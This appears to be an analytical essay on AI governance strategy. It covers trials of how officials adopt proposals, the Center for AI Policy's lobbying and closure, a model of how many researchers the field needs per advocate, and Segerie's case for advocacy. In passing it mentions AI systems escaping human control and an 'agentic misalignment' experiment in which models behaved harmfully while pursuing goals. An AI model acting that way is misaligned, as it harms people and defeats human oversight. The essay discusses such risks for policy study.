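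Intuitions about which findings officials will adopt deserve some suspicion. Before publishing their results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, including researchers and staff of similar behavioural teams, to predict them. The forecasters guessed an overall adoption rate of 32 per cent, close to the actual 27. But they expected the rate to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, and the difference was 55 points.

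### Experiments that AI governance researchers could run

Some decisions about AI resemble the ones in these experiments. Many of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States face the same narrow choices when they draft AI bills. One is whether to require regular reviews of a law's compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Such a clause is inexpensive, and few people would lobby against it.

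Researchers could copy the Brazilian design and add a group that hears the recommendation without the evidence. An association that legislators already trust would randomly divide them into thirds. It would invite one third to a session that recommends review clauses in AI bills and presents the evidence that thresholds become outdated. Another third would hear only the recommendation, and the rest would hear nothing. For two years afterwards, readers who did not know which group each legislator was in would check every AI bill those legislators introduced for a review clause. The researchers would publish their plan in advance so that they could not later switch to a measure that made the results look better.

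The main difficulty is size, since a trial needs about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 3.8 points among all invited mayors in Brazil, from the same 32 per cent baseline. Three such groups would take nearly every state legislator in the United States, and most of them will never write an AI bill. Legislators would also share the information with colleagues in other groups. Inviting whole legislatures would prevent that but leave only 50 units to compare. A smaller trial could still measure attendance and changes in belief. It would also need presenters who are good at talking to politicians, who some writers think are scarcer than researchers.

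To study rare national decisions, several institutes could pool their finished proposals and draw lots to decide which ones their staff would promote through meetings in the first year and which would wait. No institute has time to promote everything it writes, so some proposals would go unpromoted even without a lottery. If promotion raised the chance of adoption from 10 to 20 per cent, the institutes would need about 200 proposals in each group to have the same 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Collecting that many would take years, which is a reason to agree on common records soon.

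Registering predictions does not require random assignment. *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) collected forecasts through a ten-minute survey on a public website. Before publishing a proposal, an institute could similarly ask outsiders how likely a named government is to adopt the measure by a given date. It should include officials among them, because government workers predicted a 22-point advantage in adoption for existing messages, twice the average forecast but less than half the actual advantage. The forecasts would also record a rough estimate of what would have happened without the proposal. If outsiders had put the chance of a new rule at 90 per cent before the paper appeared, the institute could claim little credit when the rule passed.

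## The dispute over research and advocacy

A trial on state legislators would need presenters who can hold a politician's attention, and some campaigners think AI governance has far too few of them. One such campaigner is Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied the US Congress from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. As its funds dwindled, he wrote a series of essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), arguing that the field should move staff and money from research to advocacy. If he is right, the field has too few advocates for much of its research to influence decisions.

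### What the Center for AI Policy did

The Center for AI Policy began with a grant from Lightspeed Grants and gifts from private donors. Its founding team was four volunteers with no political experience, and it never had more than ten employees. The team focused on Congress because its laws outlast presidents and can override state laws.

The group's main product was a model law, first published in April 2024. It would require developers of the most powerful models to hire private auditors, and a small government office could block a release if an audit was inadequate. Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share liability for it, sellers of AI chips would report large sales, and officials could act immediately against a system that was escaping human control. Green-Lowe did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, because congressional staff responded to that idea with blank stares.

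By spring 2025 he counted 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events and 46 appearances in the press. These figures measure effort. His evidence of influence was thinner:

- Three congressional offices accepted his group's edits to their draft bills. He withheld their names, as Washington custom requires, and none of the bills passed.
- The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It was the only listed supporter of a bill to fund customer checks by sellers of synthetic DNA.
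- Representative Tom Kean Jr., a candidate it had endorsed, later sent AI companies questions that echoed its candidate survey.

The edits would be the strongest evidence if outsiders could see them, because changed wording shows that advice reached a text. Kean's letter is weaker evidence. He asked about security promises the companies had already made in public, so he could have written much the same letter without the survey. A former member of the policy team, who still thought the work valuable, wrote that the group did not really know what its impact had been.

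### Why the money ran out

CAIP spent about $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left in May 2025. Green-Lowe had unsuccessfully applied for funding from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and several others. Some replied that they had better options or no longer thought politics was a promising way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that the group was a poor investment. He said none offered a specific criticism.

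The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work that June and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills and for a network of volunteers, and estimated that restarting would require about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders, who he thought employed too many academics and too few people with political experience, and judged applications too informally. His former colleague blamed the group more, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and disagreed internally about strategy, and that two early members had left. Tax law also made it harder for the group to raise money, because American donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that lobbies as freely as CAIP did, and many foundations cannot give to one at all.

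Some potential donors reasoned that when every large funder turns a group down, the funders probably know something they would rather not publish. That is a fair reason for caution but weak evidence about CAIP, because funders would have been just as silent if they shared a prejudice against lobbying. Not every funder refused, either, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group more than once. CAIP's closure therefore does not show whether advocacy works or whether funders undervalue it.

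### Why ideas do not enact themselves

Green-Lowe contrasts governance with technical safety research. Engineers want models that follow instructions, so a cheap method of making them do so will spread by itself. A rule that slows down a release takes profit and power from the people who run AI companies, so they will fight it. A company also keeps most of the gains from releasing a risky model, while everyone shares the danger.

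Even a proposal without opponents has to compete for time. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology contains 20 topics with 25 proposals each, a proposal gets one hour a year, which he thinks interruptions reduce to 20 or 30 minutes. Few people can learn what a neural network is and judge a licensing scheme in that time, so someone has to make the case in person, repeatedly.

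He then sorts work by how many steps it is from changing a developer's incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Persuading the legislator is one step away, drafting the text is two, and commenting on somebody else's proposal is three. Papers that compare approaches or forecast the future are four steps away, and he thinks most AI governance research is like this. Each step can fail, so a distant paper is worth writing only if many people work on the later steps.

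The Windfall Clause, which never had an organised sponsor, fits this account.

### How he counted

Green-Lowe looked up staff on the websites of American organisations and on LinkedIn. He counted people titled "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people with titles such as "communications director" as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two groups. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1.

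He left out government employees, professors without a post at a relevant institute, most students and everyone in technical safety. He also left out opponents of AI regulation, the research group Epoch AI, researchers based in Britain, and his own staff, who were about to lose their jobs. He did not publish the list, to protect people's privacy, but offered to show it to some people who asked. Few readers can therefore check his judgements about individuals. Readers can still use his published figures to check how much the exclusions matter.

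| Counting rule | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's main count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Credit researchers with some part-time advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

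The third row is his own adjustment, which assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. Researchers outnumber advocates by well over two to one under every rule, so the imbalance is real if job titles are a fair guide. But titles sometimes mislead, as with Jeff Alstott of RAND, who would count as a researcher despite his part in the 2023 executive order.

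### Is 3.6 to 1 the wrong ratio?

Green-Lowe argues by analogy that it is. A surveyor is worth hiring if a thousand builders will use the plan, but with two builders on the site the surveyor should pick up a hammer. The analogy assumes that a little support work goes a long way and that more adds almost nothing. A simple model makes the assumption explicit:

output = A × R^k

Here A is the number of advocates, R is the number of researchers, and k measures how much research helps each advocate. If the total staff is fixed and one person moves from research to advocacy, the extra advocate raises output by a fraction of about 1/A, and the lost researcher lowers it by about k/R. These effects balance when R/A = k, so the best number of researchers per advocate is k.

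The current mix would then be right only if k were about 3.6. At that value, doubling the amount of research would make each advocate about twelve times as effective (2 to the power 3.6), which is very hard to believe. The table shows what other values of k imply for the 258 people in his count.

| k | Best number of researchers per advocate | Effect on each advocate of doubling research | Gain in output from moving to the best mix |
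|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.26 times as effective | 137% |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 101% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 48% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times | 12% |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 12 times | none |

Green-Lowe describes the value of the field's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. If quality grew in proportion to the number of researchers, half the staff should be advocates. If each additional paper adds less than the one before, which seems likely, advocates should be the majority.

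The model's largest omission is research that reaches decision-makers without advocates. The model implies that a field with no advocates achieves nothing, but METR took its proposal for safety frameworks straight to Anthropic, and CSET's former staff brought their own proposals into the White House. The model also leaves out the value of research beyond the written product, which Dafoe estimates at 80 per cent of the total.

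If k is 1/2 and there are 3.6 researchers per advocate, a new researcher adds about 14 per cent as much as a new advocate by making the existing advocates more effective. The current mix is then best only if the researcher's direct influence adds the other 86 per cent, or 72 per cent if k is 1. METR's and RAND's staff may well have had that much direct influence, but a typical paper on a think tank's website almost certainly does not.

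The model also omits factors that favour advocacy. Papers last, so today's advocates can use everything written since 2018, and fewer new papers are needed each year. Green-Lowe accepts that concentrating on research was right a decade ago, when the field had no basic concepts. Another omission counts against advocacy. The model treats every advocate as equally useful, but staffers have limited time, so the hundredth advocate may mostly repeat the first. American advocates can also use British papers, which makes a national ratio hard to interpret. The most serious problem is that output in the model can never be negative, although effective advocacy for a harmful law does more damage than ineffective advocacy.

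### The view from Paris

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie heads CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, and spends much of his time meeting officials. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argues that companies and governments already know of useful safety measures but do not apply them because the people in charge do not believe the danger is real. He guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

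He discloses at the outset that his organisation does the work he wants funded, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He also says that he published quickly and expects that some of his claims will not hold up on reflection.

Segerie's team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for certain words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". A reader objected that people can describe a danger without using those words. The reader had an AI model classify every submission and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then used another model to help him reread 64 submissions that his own tool had flagged, and found that only about nine, or 0.6 per cent of the total, discussed human extinction or permanent disempowerment.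 Both counts can be right because they measure different things, but the reader's is the fairer test of whether the subject is absent. Neither shows what officials think, because the submissions came largely from outside organisations.

His evidence on access to the European Commission comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten. The count shows whom officials heard from, but the EU still adopted its AI Act the following year. Companies may have weakened the Act in those meetings, but the count isn't enough to establish that.

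He reports faster change in Congress. By mid-2026, 39 members had publicly discussed superhuman AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and he says the number doubles about every five and a half months. That rate cannot have held for the whole period, because seven doublings in some 40 months would have turned even two members into more than 250. It probably describes only recent growth. If it does hold for the past year, most of the 39 spoke up after CAIP had closed, perhaps because other groups lobbied them or because the news of 2026 was alarming.

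Segerie reports one success from outside his own organisation. A single employee of the campaign group ControlAI, Samuel Buteau, assembled a cross-party group of Canadian MPs who signed a statement on the risks of superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Like the mayors in the Brazilian experiment, the MPs acted after somebody approached them. Unlike that experiment, the Canadian case has no control group, so nobody can compare the outcome with what would have happened without Buteau.

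Segerie wants between one and three advocates for every researcher, which in the staffing model means a k between 1/3 and 1. He concedes that one conversation achieves little. The best-known study of long doorstep conversations, by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, found that ten minutes shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. Segerie concludes that officials must hear the message repeatedly from independent people, and that funders are wrong to reject a second group on the grounds that another already covers the subject. The same result could also mean that even many more advocates would change opinion slowly.

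More advocates would not help if they avoided talking about AI's risks. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, sent a joint letter to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign the letter. Segerie admits that CeSIA had also removed the page on risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets.

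### The case against shifting resources

Critics of a shift to advocacy worry most that it can make things worse, because a failed campaign can turn half of a legislature against an idea. Failed research usually just wastes effort, although research can also do harm. Warnings about superintelligence, for example, may have prompted a race to build it.

Some of them blame the 2023 executive order. They think safety advocates worked with the Biden administration because it held power, and that Republicans came to oppose a subject that had been fairly neutral because the administration had adopted the advocates' ideas. Green-Lowe thinks this opposition was broad but shallow, and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Segerie's list of 39 members of Congress supports Green-Lowe's view, since it includes 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats. A bipartisan law would also have been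 much harder to repeal than the order was.

Durable laws also preserve mistakes. On average, Congress fully repeals less than one of its laws per two-year term, so a mistake in a federal statute may last for decades. CAIP chose Congress because its laws last. The policy writer Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, argues that acting early would lock in bad rules, and he trusts the government less than Segerie does. Segerie attributes their disagreement to different estimates of the odds of disaster. If there is an even chance that AI takes over, a clumsy law is a minor harm by comparison, but someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand will reasonably prefer to wait. Advocates can reduce the risk of locking in bad rules by writing an expiry date or a compulsory review into the law.

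Another danger is that campaigners raise fear without offering anything concrete to do. The researcher Richard Ngo argues that people then put their energy into racing, or into founding new companies, as OpenAI's founders did. Segerie replies that campaigners now have concrete requests, such as enforcing the EU's code of practice. He accepts from his own experience that organisations known as campaigners may also lose invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings, and suggests that some groups should work inside institutions while others press from outside.

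Advocates also need proposals that will survive scrutiny. Green-Lowe holds that whether a law passes depends more on the news and the strength of a coalition than on the law's quality, and that a tenth or a fifth of the field is enough to do the drafting. That may be true of passing a law, but California's audit bills were held up because it was unclear who could audit AI companies. More lobbying would not have settled that, and a law that ignored the problem might have produced worthless audits.

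Even supporters of advocacy see a need for some research. Segerie would still fund work on whether AI systems can have experiences, on risks that could reverse his own recommendations, and on which arguments persuade officials. He also uses research in his advocacy. Every presentation he gives to policymakers includes an experiment on "agentic misalignment" in which leading models behaved harmfully while pursuing their goals.

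Research can also correct an advocate's instincts. The non-profit Social Change Lab tested descriptions of eleven harms from AI on about 3,500 people in 2026. People raised job loss most readily, but its description was among the weakest at making them willing to act. Reading about AI in warfare increased their worry about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

### What leaders and funders preferred in 2026

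In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how the field should divide its resources. Segerie cites the result as support for advocacy, because the top priorities were advocacy, policy and governance. But policy and governance include research as well as lobbying, so the ranking does not show whether attendees wanted more research or more lobbying.

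The published results cover 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who attend such a meeting are more worried than experts in general. Worried people have more reason to accept the risks of advocacy, so a less worried group might have ranked the options differently.

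Spending had heavily favoured research. CAIP's former policy staffer estimated in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, though he thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 per cent because many grants are private. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. Open Philanthropy was open to some lobbying, since it had recommended a significant grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger group with a broader and more moderate programme than CAIP's.

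In 2026 Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argued that many people about to join research organisations such as METR, RAND and GovAI would do more good by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others. Segerie considers her argument closely related to his own. She does rank another activity above research, but that activity is building up the field, which Dafoe had already called the main reason to fund research.
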